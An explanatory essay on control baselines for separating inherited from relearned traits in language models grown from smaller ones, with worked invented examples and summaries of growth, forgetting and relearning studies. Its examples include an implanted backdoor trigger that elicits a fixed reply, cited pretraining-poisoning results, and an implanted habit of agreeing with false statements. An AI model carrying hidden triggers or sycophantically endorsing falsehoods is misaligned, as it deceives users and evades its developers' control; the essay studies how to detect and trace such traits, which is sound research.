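# Control baselines for separating inheritance from relearning in grown language models

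## What does it mean for a grown model to inherit a trait rather than relearn it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Most developers train each new model from random weights. In model growth, developers instead enlarge a small trained model by a fixed rule and train the enlarged version further, which can reduce the training needed. *Stacking Your Transformers* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a grown model with 7 billion parameters that needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss (the average prediction error) that an ordinary model of the same size reached after 300 billion.

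Growth also raises the question of what else passes from the small model to the large one. Suppose both models associate nurses with women and engineers with men. The large model may have inherited this trait, meaning any measurable behaviour of interest, from the small one, or it may have learned it from the large amount of text it processed after it was enlarged. If the trait came from the small model, developers should repair or replace that model before growing it. If the later text taught the trait, a clean small model will not help, and developers need to fix the training data instead.

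### Notation and a running example

The base model is the small model, which has n parameters and was trained on d tokens. A growth operator is the rule that turns its weights into the larger model's starting weights. The larger model, called the grown model, has N = gn parameters, where g is the growth factor, and it then trains on D more tokens. Du and colleagues use the same symbols and count only non-embedding parameters, which leaves out the table that converts tokens into vectors. This is why they describe growth from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters as a growth factor of about 4.

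In an invented example, a base model has n = 250 million parameters and has been trained on d = 10 billion tokens. Its developers grow it by a factor of g = 4, to N = 1 billion parameters, and train the grown model on D = 20 billion more tokens. These settings are ordinary. Du and colleagues also used base models trained on 10 billion tokens and grew them by a factor of about 4. The base model in the example has two traits. It links occupations to genders in the usual stereotyped way, and it replies to a certain nonsense phrase with a fixed sentence because its developers deliberately trained it to. The second is an implanted trait. Researchers implant such traits so that they can follow what happens to them later.

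### How growth operators work

Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. A growth operator can enlarge a base model by adding layers (depth growth) or widening the existing ones (width growth). The operator is function-preserving if, before further training, the larger model gives exactly the same output as the base model for every input x: f(x; base weights) = f(x; grown starting weights).

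Stacking is the simplest way to add depth. With g = 4, a 6-layer base model becomes a 24-layer model by repeating layers 1 to 6 four times. Stacking does not preserve the base model's function. The second copy of layer 1 receives the output of layer 6, a kind of input that layer 1 never received in training, so the predictions change. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes a gradual form of stacking in which each growth step duplicates a block of layers in the middle of the network, together with the optimizer's running averages for those layers. The copies then diverge as training continues.

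Neuron splitting widens a network by copying a neuron's incoming weights to a new neuron, so both produce the same activation, and dividing the outgoing weight between them. For example, a neuron with activation 3 and outgoing weight 0.8 contributes 2.4 to the next layer. After the split, two neurons with activation 3 and weight 0.4 contribute 1.2 each, so the total is still 2.4. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced neuron splitting for image classifiers as part of the first function-preserving growth method of the deep learning era. Identical neurons receive identical updates and would remain duplicates, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise when nothing else in training separates them. The noise means the larger network only approximately preserves the original's output. Du and colleagues found that in transformers, neuron splitting cannot preserve the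 output of RMSNorm, a common layer that rescales each vector by its overall size.

A third type of operator inserts new layers whose contribution starts at zero. A transformer layer maps x to x + B(x), where B(x) is the correction. If the operator multiplies the correction by a gate α and sets α = 0, the new layer passes x through unchanged. Setting the layer's final output weights to zero has the same effect. Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, achieved this by zeroing the normalisation inside each new layer. All three methods preserve the model's function exactly. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, grew a 12-layer model of 253 million parameters to 48 layers and 857 million parameters, and the largest difference between the two models' raw outputs on a test batch was 0.00.

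Developers can also turn a dense model, in which every token uses every weight, into a mixture of experts. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki et al. (2022) replaced half of the model's feed-forward blocks with sets of experts, typically 32, each an identical copy of the original block. A small new network, the router, assigns tokens to experts. The router starts with random weights, and it can scale down a token's output or leave the token with no expert. In its usual form, this operator is therefore not function-preserving, and performance drops at first.

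If the growth operator preserves function exactly, the grown model initially shows a trait to the same degree as the base model, but later training can change that. Lok froze all the original weights and trained only the new layers on a different body of text. Perplexity on the old text, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, rose from 25.9 to between 92 and 93. The model lost much of what it could do even though the base model's weights were unchanged. Lok's figures probably overstate the loss in routine growth, because switching to a new kind of text is harsher than continuing with a similar mixture.

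Efficient training also doesn't require a growth operator to preserve the base model's function exactly. Stacking breaks the function, yet it trained fastest among the operators that Du and colleagues compared. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) shrank the base model's weights to 40 per cent of their size, padded them with zeros and added noise. The resulting model recovered the base model's loss within a few steps. Developers who care mainly about cost therefore have good reason to choose an operator that disturbs the base model's behaviour, and it is then uncertain whether the grown model has the trait even immediately after growth.

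### Five explanations for the same observation

Inheritance means that the trait is present after growth and further training because the base model had it. In the simplest case, the operator copies the weights responsible for the trait, and they still work after later training. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They studied induction heads, components that attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and so help a model continue a repeated pattern. They grew a model in steps from four layers to 36, with about 3 billion parameters at its final size, and traced its twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training back through the copying. All twelve descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of them came from just two heads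 that were already strong before the first growth step.

Relearning means that the grown model acquires the trait from data it sees after growth. This is a serious possibility for any trait a model can learn from ordinary text. In the running example, the added tokens outnumber the base model's tokens by two to one. If both sets come from the same web pages, they contain the same stereotypes about nurses and engineers.

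Facilitated relearning lies between these two. The grown model loses the trait and then reacquires it from later data, faster because the base model once had it. A model that no longer shows a behaviour may still carry traces of it, and these can speed up later learning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examined facts that a model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer produce in answer to any test question. The statements of those facts kept about 69 per cent of their increase in log-probability from the original training. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that models reacquired lost facts faster than they learned comparable new ones.

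Growth itself may also produce or strengthen a trait. Kapl and colleagues compared their grown model with a model of the same final depth that they had trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The grown model made more use of the text in its context window. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it scored about 7 percentage points higher on grade-school mathematics problems. This difference may not come from copying layers, however. In a smaller experiment in the same work, on an image-labelling task, a grown 12-layer model differed from a 12-layer model trained from scratch in how far it relied on context, and resembled the 4-layer model from which it had grown. An apparent effect of growth may therefore be inherited from the shallower model. When Du and colleagues stacked untrained layers, the result performed about as well as a model trained from scratch,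 so copying alone does little for the loss.

The last candidate is faster convergence. A grown model starts ahead, so it may reach the stage at which a trait appears sooner than a from-scratch model does, without inheriting the trait from the base model. Mallik and colleagues found that grown models converge faster early in training, and that the advantage shrinks as the growth factor and the token budget increase. Kapl and colleagues tested models on a version of the labelling task that could be solved only by using the context. The grown model acquired the ability earlier than the 12-layer model trained from scratch, but by one million steps all the models were close to 100 per cent. A researcher who stopped halfway would have mistaken this earlier learning for a trait peculiar to the grown model.

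The explanations predict different results when the researcher changes the base model, the added data or the starting weights. The table lists the predictions for cases where only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | If the base model had lacked the trait | If the added tokens could not teach it | In a from-scratch model trained on the added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Absent | Present | Absent |
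| Relearning | Present, equally soon | Absent | Present |
| Facilitated relearning | Present, but later | Absent | Present, but later |
| Effect of growth | Present | Present, if growth alone suffices | Absent, unless size alone produces it |
| Faster convergence | Present, equally soon | Absent | Present, but later |

Real cases will often mix inheritance and relearning. In the work of Kapl and colleagues, for example, a single ability uses copied components, relies more on context and is acquired earlier.

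### Why one grown model cannot distinguish them

In the running example, the base model might complete 70 of 100 test sentences with the stereotyped pronoun, and the grown model 72 after 20 billion added tokens. These scores, also invented, fit every row of the table, because each row is a claim about what would happen under some other condition, and one grown model has only one base, one set of added tokens and one growth operator.

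Measuring a trait such as a stereotype more often does not show whether the grown model inherited or relearned it. If the score never dips between growth and the end of training, the base model's weights may have carried the trait throughout, or they may have lost their influence while the added text taught the trait anew quickly enough to offset the loss. If the score falls at growth and then recovers, the model may have lost and relearned the trait, but growth can also disturb a mechanism without destroying it. Kapl and colleagues saw early growth steps briefly disrupt induction behaviour, which then recovered quickly, and most of the strongest heads at the end were still descendants of the early ones.

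Looking inside the model helps more, since tracing copied heads shows where a component came from. But it does not show whether the grown model would have developed an equivalent component without the copying.

### Inheritance as a counterfactual

That last point suggests defining a trait as inherited if the grown model would lack it had the base model lacked it. This definition also allows for degrees of inheritance. Let T be the grown model's score on a test of the trait, and let T₀ be the score it would have had if the base model had lacked the trait and everything else had been the same. The inherited part of the score is T − T₀.

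No one can observe T₀ directly, because the same model cannot both have and lack the trait. Researchers can estimate it with a grown clean model, which they grow and train the same way from a matched base model that never had the trait. No published work appears to have made this comparison along with all the others in the table.

Under this definition, whether a trait counts as inherited depends on D, the amount of added training. In facilitated relearning, for example, the trait may have returned after 5 billion added tokens while the grown clean model still lacks it, so the difference is large. By 20 billion tokens, the grown clean model may have acquired the trait too, and the difference is close to zero. A claim of inheritance should therefore specify the amount of added training.

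A more serious objection to the counterfactual test is that some traits have two sufficient causes. A house with two heaters stays warm if either one fails, but it would be odd to say that neither heats it. Similarly, the from-scratch model of Kapl and colleagues formed working induction heads, so the grown model would very probably have formed them even if its base had lacked them. The test therefore implies that the grown model did not inherit its ability to continue patterns, even though ten of its twelve strongest heads are copies of copies of two early ones. This makes the test too strict for someone who wants to know how the model is built. But it is the right test for a developer deciding whether to replace the base model, because replacing it will not remove a trait that would appear anyway.

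### Triggers and naturally taught traits

How hard T₀ is to estimate depends largely on the trait. The nonsense phrase in the running example is arbitrary, so ordinary text will almost never pair it with the planted reply. Unless the developers reuse the contaminated text by mistake, 20 billion added tokens can hardly teach the response again, and T₀ is close to zero. If the grown model still gives the planted reply to 60 of 100 prompts that contain the phrase, and not to prompts without it, nearly all of that score is inherited. The exact score may still depend on other things, including model size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted triggers worked more often in larger models, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

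A social bias, by contrast, can be learned from ordinary pretraining data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traced biased behaviour to imbalances in how that data represents people, and found that models can amplify those imbalances. Almost any model trained on the added tokens will learn the occupational stereotype. If the grown model scores 72 and a grown clean model would score 69, only 3 points are inherited, and the other 69 would have been there whatever the base model was like.

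This makes an arbitrary trigger easier to study than a stereotype, but it also limits what the trigger can show about other traits. Nothing in the added data supports the planted reply, so its survival measures how long a trait lasts without reinforcement, whereas the stereotype is reinforced throughout training. If the trigger fades within 20 billion tokens, that is not evidence that the bias will fade too. Even if the trigger survives, the same model may have relearned the bias from the added data rather than inherited it from its base.

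## What does a grown model that never had the trait show?

The score of a grown clean model estimates T₀. Subtracting it from the score of the grown model under study leaves the inherited part of the trait, plus the effect of any other difference between the two models, so most of the effort goes into matching them.

### Building a matched pair

Researchers start two base models from the same random weights and train them on the same documents in the same order, except for the documents that carry the trait. In the running example, 10 million of the base model's 10 billion tokens might come from short dialogues in which the planted reply follows the nonsense phrase. At the same points in training, the clean base model receives dialogues of the same length on the same subjects, without that pairing. They then apply the same growth operator to both models and train them on the same 20 billion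 added tokens with the same learning rates. If the operator adds noise or a random router, both models should get the same random values.

Topic and format matter because documents containing the trait also teach a model other things. If the researchers deleted the dialogues, the clean model would train on fewer tokens and less dialogue, and might then respond differently to any prompt in dialogue form. Replacing the dialogues with encyclopedia articles would restore the token count but not the format. The strictest replacement keeps both the nonsense phrase and the planted reply but puts them in separate dialogues, so that both models train on the phrase and the reply but only one trains on them together. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* similarly uses control models trained on the same names and answers as the models that learned the facts, but without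 any statement connecting them.

A clean base model is harder to build for a trait that models learn from ordinary text. Researchers can edit sentences about nurses and engineers so that both genders appear equally often, which barely changes topic or length. But they will miss many sentences that only imply a nurse's gender, so the clean base model will still have a weak form of the stereotype. If the grown model inherits some of it, the estimate of T₀ will be too high and the inherited part will look too small.

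If all the trait-bearing documents come late in base training, the two models can share a single run up to that point. For example, if the dialogues appear only in the last 500 million of 10 billion tokens, the models can share the first 9.5 billion. However, a trait learned in the last 5 per cent of training may not last as long as one learned throughout.

Even the two models in a well-matched pair differ by chance, because the first replaced document changes the weights slightly and later training can amplify the change. Researchers therefore need several pairs, each with different starting weights, and should compare any difference with the spread among models that share a history and differ only in their random seed. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings*, the margin set in advance for calling two histories equivalent was smaller than this spread, so two models with the same history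 would have failed the test.

### Why removing a trait does not make a base model clean

A trait that no longer shows can still leave traces in a model. Training the implanted base model until the trait disappears, then growing the result, would take less compute but may not give a clean control. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, forgotten facts left such traces. When the model failed to produce those facts, about two-thirds of its answers gave the fact it had learned most recently. The newer fact had replaced the older one in the answers without erasing it from the model.

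Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found a similar effect in speech recognition models that they trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. To track how a model lost its German after switching to French, they connected its encoder, which processes the audio, to the original German decoder as the encoder changed. Within 4,000 updates, accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, close to the 25.4 per cent that the decoder reached on shuffled input, so by this measure the model had lost its German. Yet models with early exposure to a language later learned it 14 per cent faster than models without that exposure. Traces of the early language were mainly in the lowest four of the encoder's twelve layers, and replacing the earliest layers with those of a model that had not switched languages removed a significant part of the advantage.

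A growth operator that copies layers would also copy any traces of the trait left in a repaired base model, and training on the added text may then bring the trait back sooner than it would produce it in a clean model. Suppose a repaired model scores 20 per cent after growth, where a clean one would score 10. If an implanted model scores 40, comparing it with the repaired model would suggest that it inherited 20 points, when it inherited 30.

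Matching the behaviour more closely may not help. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* describes earlier work by others that matched a formerly capable model's behaviour to that of a model never exposed to the capability. The formerly capable model still recovered the capability faster.

Developers who discover a bias in a trained base model need to know whether they can repair the model or must train a new one. To find out, they can grow the repaired model alongside the clean one. If the repaired model's successor shows the bias more often than the clean model's, the repair was incomplete.

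### How growth changes the network

A model trained from scratch has never had the implanted trait either, and developers may already have one as a baseline for measuring the compute saved by growth. But it differs from the grown implanted model in two ways, because it had neither the implanted base nor the growth. The lack of growth matters because growth changes how a network works as well as how fast it trains.

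In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) compared a conventionally trained model with two models grown to the same depth four layers at a time. They did this at two sizes, training 360-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and 1.7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens. One grown model at each size used MIDAS, an existing method that copies the middle block of four layers. The other used LIDAS, their own variant, which copies the four layers around the exact middle of the network, even where these belong to two different blocks. The reasoning primitives in the table are small synthetic tasks, such as copying words or working out a variable's final value after several assignments.

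| Model | Held-out loss | Factual questions (F1) | Maths word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, conventional | 2.18 | 14.50 | 3.69 | 30.06 |
| 360M, MIDAS | 2.18 | 13.75 | 4.39 | 28.18 |
| 360M, LIDAS | 2.16 | 14.57 | 4.36 | 31.20 |
| 1.7B, conventional | 1.96 | 18.61 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| 1.7B, MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.50 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| 1.7B, LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.08 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

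At 1.7 billion parameters, the LIDAS model had the same loss as the conventional model and was only slightly better at factual questions, but it scored 12.5 points higher on the reasoning primitives. At 360 million parameters the differences were small, and the MIDAS model did worse than the conventional one on the primitives. Because the effect varies with model size, operator and task, researchers cannot estimate T₀ by adding a fixed correction to a from-scratch score.

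The grown models also used their layers differently. Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each layer of the larger models to read off a prediction before the remaining layers had run. On a variable-assignment task, the conventional model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while both grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Swapping groups of four neighbouring layers did relatively little damage to the grown models. When the researchers swapped groups of eight in the middle of the network, the conventional model fell to chance and the grown models stayed above it. In the grown models, the contribution of attention, the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens, also followed a pattern that repeated every four layers, which matches the size of the blocks added during growth.

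Greater use of the later layers may not be what improves reasoning. In the same experiments, a conventionally trained 1.7-billion-parameter model with differently scaled normalisation layers scored 44.38 per cent on the primitives, more than the MIDAS model. Yet it relied on its later layers less than the ordinary conventional model did. The cause does not matter for estimating T₀, because the grown clean model has been through the same growth as the implanted one and its score includes whatever growth does to the network.

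How readily a model learns from new data matters more for T₀. In *From Growing to Looping*, a LIDAS model rose above chance on a variable-assignment task after fine-tuning on 64 examples, while a conventional model was still close to chance after 128. If grown models also learn stereotypes more readily from the added text, a from-scratch model will underestimate T₀, and researchers will attribute to the base model what the added text taught. The evidence so far concerns reasoning tasks and gradual growth, so it may not apply to biases or to models enlarged in a single step.

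*Stacking Your Transformers* helps separate the effect of copying layers from the effect of what those layers have learned. Du and colleagues took base models trained on 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 billion tokens and stacked them by a factor of 4, producing grown models with 410 million, 1.1 billion or 3 billion parameters. They compared the results after equal numbers of training operations. Untrained bases gave no clear advantage over training from scratch, but just 1 billion tokens of base training made the grown model train considerably faster.

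An experiment on inheritance could also include such an untrained base, which goes through the same operator but has no trait to pass on. It cannot replace the clean base model, which should have learned everything the implanted model has except the trait. Du and colleagues measured loss and accuracy on standard benchmarks, so their result does not show that copying layers has no effect on traits. Two models with the same loss can behave very differently, as Kapl and colleagues found with 1.7-billion-parameter models.

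### Adding the ungrown pair

The grown pair shows how much of a trait the grown model inherited, but not whether growth made inheritance more or less likely, because further training can weaken a trait in a model of any size. To measure the effect of growth, researchers also need an ungrown pair, made by training the same implanted and clean base models on the same added tokens without growing them.

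Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made half of this comparison in *Inherit4Rec*, using a short-video recommender. They grew a model from 0.31 billion to 1 billion parameters and found that it ranked videos significantly better than the original model did after continued training. They wanted to know whether the larger model was better, not where its behaviour came from, so they didn't need a clean pair.

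As an invented example, take an implanted habit of agreeing with false statements in the prompt. Ordinary text contains some agreement of this kind, so even clean models occasionally show it. After training on the added tokens, the four models agree with the following shares of false statements:

| | Implanted | Clean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Ungrown | 55% | 5% | 50 points |

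The inherited part is 30 points with growth and 50 points without it. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in differences:

(40 − 10) − (55 − 5) = 30 − 50 = −20 points.

Growth has therefore reduced inheritance by 20 points. Comparing only the two implanted models would give a reduction of 15 points, from 55 to 40. But among the clean models, agreement with the false statements is 5 points higher in the grown one, which hides part of the loss.

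This calculation assumes that the grown and ungrown pairs differ only in growth. Developers often raise the learning rate again when they start training a grown model, and a high learning rate can itself weaken a trait. If only the grown pair gets this restart, the calculated effect of growth will include the effect of the restart. The same applies to the optimizer's running averages, which influence the size of each update. Zhang and colleagues kept these averages for the inherited weights and set them to zero for the new ones. An ungrown model used as a control for that setup has no new weights, so it should keep all its averages.

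Even with these precautions, the 20 points combine several effects. The operator may have damaged the trait at once, or the extra parameters may have helped the model learn other responses from the added text. Testing all four models immediately after growth helps separate these possibilities. If the operator is function-preserving, all of the trait's decline must happen during later training. With stacking, some of the decline may be there from the start, since Du and colleagues recorded a spike in training loss right after they stacked their models.

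The result also needs a margin of error. If the researchers test each of the four models on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts, sampling gives the difference in differences a standard error of 2.5 points, so the estimate of −20 is eight standard errors from zero. Using more prompts would reduce this error but not the variation between training runs, which the researchers can measure only by training more sets of four models.

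### Percentage points and log-odds

Percentage points become misleading when a trait is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose the implant is much stronger, so that both implanted models agree with 99 per cent of the false statements, while the clean models remain at 10 and 5 per cent. The difference in differences is then −5 points, all from the clean models. Growth may have weakened the implanted habit considerably, but the test can't detect this while the habit still determines almost every answer.

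Log-odds are less compressed than percentage points at the extremes. The log-odds of a response with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the original example, the log-odds are −0.41 for the grown implanted model and −2.20 for the grown clean model, a difference of 1.79. For the ungrown models, they are 0.20 and −2.94, a difference of 3.15. The difference in differences is −1.35, so growth reduced inheritance in log-odds as well as in percentage points.

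The two scales can also give opposite results. If the ungrown models had scored 20 and 2 per cent, the inherited part would be 18 points without growth and 30 with it, so growth would seem to have strengthened inheritance. In log-odds, the difference would be 2.51 without growth and 1.79 with it, so growth would seem to have weakened it. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Percentage points measure how many more answers show the trait, which a developer needs to know to estimate harm, while log-odds measure how far the implant shifts the model's tendency from that of a clean model. A claim that growth weakens inheritance is much safer if it holds on both scales.

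Log-odds also have a weakness, because near the extremes a few answers can change them a lot. If a model shows the trait on 990 of 1,000 prompts, its log-odds are 4.6, and at 999 they are 6.9. Those nine answers add 2.3, which is more than the gap of 1.79 between the grown models in the example. At 1,000 out of 1,000 the log-odds are infinite. It is better to choose an implant that is strong enough to detect but not so strong that it determines every answer, and a pilot run can show how many trait-bearing documents that takes.

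Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to the response instead of counting responses. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* does this with the log-odds of the correct answer among eight options. It also uses a difference in differences, but compares how far each model improves from its own starting level during retraining. The main measure covers only the first 16 updates, because after that the models were approaching the ceiling and the gap in probability between them had almost closed.

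### The effect of implanting anything at all

Neutral documents match the topic and format of the trait-bearing ones, but they do not teach a fixed rule. The implanted model is trained on the same pattern thousands of times, which could change the network in ways unrelated to the pattern's content. For instance, the model might become quicker to learn any behavior in the added text. The subtraction would then count this general effect as inheritance of the trait.

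Small amounts of unusual data can have large general effects. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on 164 million tokens that described changing patterns on a grid and contained no language. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 98 billion tokens of web text. It reached the final perplexity of a model without the first stage about 1.6 times as fast, although the grid patterns made up less than 0.2 per cent of its training data. Their main comparisons kept the number of tokens, updates and training operations equal within each stage and varied only the source of the first-stage data, so they can attribute the gain to that source. The grid data came at the very beginning, when a network is easiest to shape, so an implant later in base training would probably have a smaller effect.

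An unrelated-trait control can detect such effects. Researchers implant a different trait in a third copy of the base model, using the same number of documents, the same format and the same amount of repetition. For example, they might train it to add a proverb whenever a prompt mentions the weather. They then grow this model and test how often it agrees with false statements. If it does so 13 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the grown clean model, then 3 of the 30 inherited percentage points come from implanting any trait, and the other 27 are specific to the trait being studied.

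The ungrown pair needs the same control, because growth may also change the general effect. If the ungrown model with the weather habit agrees with 6 per cent of false statements, 49 of the 50 points of difference in the ungrown pair are specific to the trait. The difference in differences for the trait-specific part is then 27 − 49 = −22 points, slightly more than the original estimate.

Plantinga and colleagues used a control of this kind for their models that switched from German to French. They trained other models on English before French and measured how closely each group's internal representations resembled those of a German model. After the switch to French, the models with early German kept 8.3 per cent more similarity than expected from a model trained only on French. The models with early English kept 6.3 per cent more, and the confidence intervals overlapped. On this measure,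 much of the apparent trace of German could have come from early training on any related language. The two groups did differ in how fast they learned German after the switch, with the early-German models learning it faster.

Their example also shows that the choice of control trait matters. English and German share many sounds, so the comparison removed those sounds from the estimate along with the general effects of early training. A more distant language would have left more of the sounds in. If the trait under study is an implanted habit of agreeing with false statements, a habit of praising the user would be too similar to serve as the control. It might make the model more agreeable in general, and the comparison would then remove part of the trait under study.

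Two implanted traits can serve as unrelated-trait controls for each other. If one model learns to agree with false statements and another learns the weather habit, the same grown models yield two estimates of inheritance, one for each trait. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings* uses a similar exchange for facts, in which every fact one model learns appears in another model's training only as matched exposure.

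## What does a full-size model trained from scratch show?

A grown clean model estimates how much of a trait comes from the base model, but it does not show where the rest comes from. In the running example, the grown clean model scores 69 on the stereotype test. It may have learned the stereotype from the added text, or growth may have helped produce it. The grown pair also cannot show whether a trait that weakened after growth would have lasted better in a model that was large from the start. Models trained from scratch help with both questions, but each question needs a different model.

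### The added-data model and the two-stage model

The added-data model has the grown model's size and architecture but starts from random weights and trains only on the 20 billion added tokens, so it shows whether those tokens can teach the trait to a model of this size. The two-stage model also starts from random weights at full size, but trains first on the base model's 10 billion tokens, including the documents that implant the trait, and then on the added tokens. It shows how well the trait lasts when a large model learns it directly.

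Researchers could call either the added-data model or the two-stage model "a from-scratch baseline", and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the grown model gives the planted reply to 60 of 100 prompts containing the nonsense phrase, the added-data model to none and the two-stage model to 90. The added-data model's zero shows that the added text does not teach the reply. A reader who mistook the 90 for the added-data score would conclude that the added text does teach it and that the grown model had relearned it.

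The gap between 90 and 60 may mean that growth damaged the trait, or that the base model, with a quarter of the parameters, learned the reply less firmly. The ungrown implanted model, which continues training at 250 million parameters, can help distinguish these explanations. If it also ends at 60, growth probably did no damage. If it ends at 90, the likelier cause is growth or something that came with it, such as a new learning-rate schedule. Researchers should also test every model at the end of the first stage, because a two-stage model that never learned the reply can't be used to measure how well the reply lasts.

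For the stereotype, the added-data model is more useful than the two-stage model. If it scores 67, the added text alone teaches most of the stereotype at this size, and the grown model's 72 is weak evidence of inheritance. A two-stage score of 73 would show little, because both stages contain stereotyped text. Measuring what lasts from the first stage requires a clean twin of the two-stage model, trained on the edited first-stage documents and then on the same added tokens. If the twin scores 71, only 2 points of the two-stage model's 73 have lasted from the first stage.

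The clean twin also helps when the added-data model fails to learn a trait. The added-data model has trained on 10 billion fewer tokens than the twin, and a more capable model might learn the trait from the same text. Even the twin's result is not conclusive for grown models, because they may learn some things from fewer examples.

### What counts as the same data

| | Added-data model | Two-stage model |
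|---|---|---|
| Documents | Only those used after growth | The base model's documents, including the implant, then those used after growth |
| Order | As after growth | As in base training, then as after growth |
| Repetitions | As often as after growth | As often as in each stage |
| Tokens in the example | 20 billion | 10 billion, then 20 billion |

Two models trained on the same corpus may still be trained on different documents. *Stacking Your Transformers* used SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens. Two independent random samples of 300 billion tokens from it would share only about 48 per cent of their documents. The difference hardly matters for a stereotype that occurs throughout the corpus, but it could matter a great deal for a trait that depends on a few hundred documents.

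The same arithmetic applies to repetition across the two stages. If developers train a base model on 10 billion tokens from such a corpus and then draw 300 billion more at random, the second sample will repeat nearly half of the base model's documents. If the repeated documents include ones that carry the implant, the grown model will train on the implant again after growth. The added-data model will learn it too, which correctly shows that relearning is possible, but the experiment can no longer measure how long the implant lasts without reinforcement. Researchers should therefore keep documents that carry the implant out of the second stage.

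The order of training documents matters even when the documents and their number are the same. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, mixed examples of an invented task into ordinary training text. They added one example to every batch in one run, 10 to every tenth batch in another, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth batch. The total was the same each time, but the models learned the task less well when the gaps were long. For the two-stage model, shuffling both stages together would be the most damaging change, because the implant would then recur throughout the 30 billion tokens and the model would have no long period without it in which to forget.

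Giving the added-data model another 10 billion tokens of similar text would match the grown model's total of 30 billion, but it would also give the added-data model more opportunities to learn the trait. The stated token counts also don't equalise training compute, because the two-stage model processes the first 10 billion tokens at full size.

### How size affects what a model learns

Both from-scratch models must have the grown model's final size because a small model may fail to learn a trait that a larger one learns from the same text. Huang and colleagues explain why with a simplified network that learns many linear tasks at once. Each task has several features, the directions in the input that help to predict its answers. The utility of a feature is

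u = π × λ,

where π is the share of training examples that come from the task and λ measures how much of the task's answer the feature accounts for. The best possible network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. If four features have utilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, a network with room for three drops the last one however much data it trains on, while a network with room for four keeps it.

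A rare trait could fall below this cut-off in the base model and above it in the grown one. The trait would then appear after growth without any inheritance, because the larger model has the capacity to learn it. An added-data model of the base model's size would not learn the trait, which would wrongly suggest that the added text cannot teach it.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. One of their invented tasks required the model to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. Larger models learned the task even when it appeared too rarely for smaller models to learn it, and they kept more of what they had learned between examples. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often changed the relevant neurons in directions that affected the task. In a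 1-billion-parameter model, those updates had almost no effect on the task.

Simpler traits may depend much less on model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to respond abnormally to a trigger phrase, using three random seeds for each setting. The same 250 documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. This supports using the same number of implanted documents for the two-stage model as for the base model, even though the two-stage model is larger.

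The result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues. Connecting one phrase with one kind of response is easier than learning an ordering of 100 tokens, and most of the models that failed to learn the rare tasks had far fewer than 600 million parameters. But how model size affects triggers is not settled, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that triggers worked more often in larger models. The base model in the running example has 250 million parameters, fewer than any model that Souly and colleagues tested.

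Huang and colleagues enlarged their models mostly by widening them, whereas stacking adds layers. Quadrupling the number of layers may not create the same room for rare traits as adding the same number of parameters through wider layers. The added-data model avoids this uncertainty only if it matches the grown model's shape as well as its parameter count.

### How size affects what lasts

A trait may also last longer in the two-stage model than in the grown model because the two-stage model was large when it learned the trait. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on English until they reached the same loss, then trained them on Spanish. The larger models forgot less of their English. When the researchers kept the size at 6 million parameters and lengthened the English training, the models forgot more. They attribute both results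 to differences in spare capacity, since a nearly full model has to overwrite old information to store anything new.

In the running example, the base model trains on 40 tokens per parameter before growth. The two-stage model trains on the same text with four times as many parameters, so it gets only 10 tokens per parameter in that stage and should have more unused capacity. The difference is probably modest, because 40 tokens per parameter is far below the 17,000 that Marek and colleagues used to bring a small model close to its capacity. Growing the base model also adds capacity, and no one in these experiments grew a model between the English and Spanish training.

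In contrast, Süalp and Rezaei cite earlier work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting during fine-tuning grew worse as models increased from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. This may be because larger models start with higher scores, which leaves more room for them to drop. Marek and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing models with the same initial loss. They also found that training on samples of the old text, or on text the model had generated itself, reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Added text that resembles the base model's text could similarly protect its general abilities.

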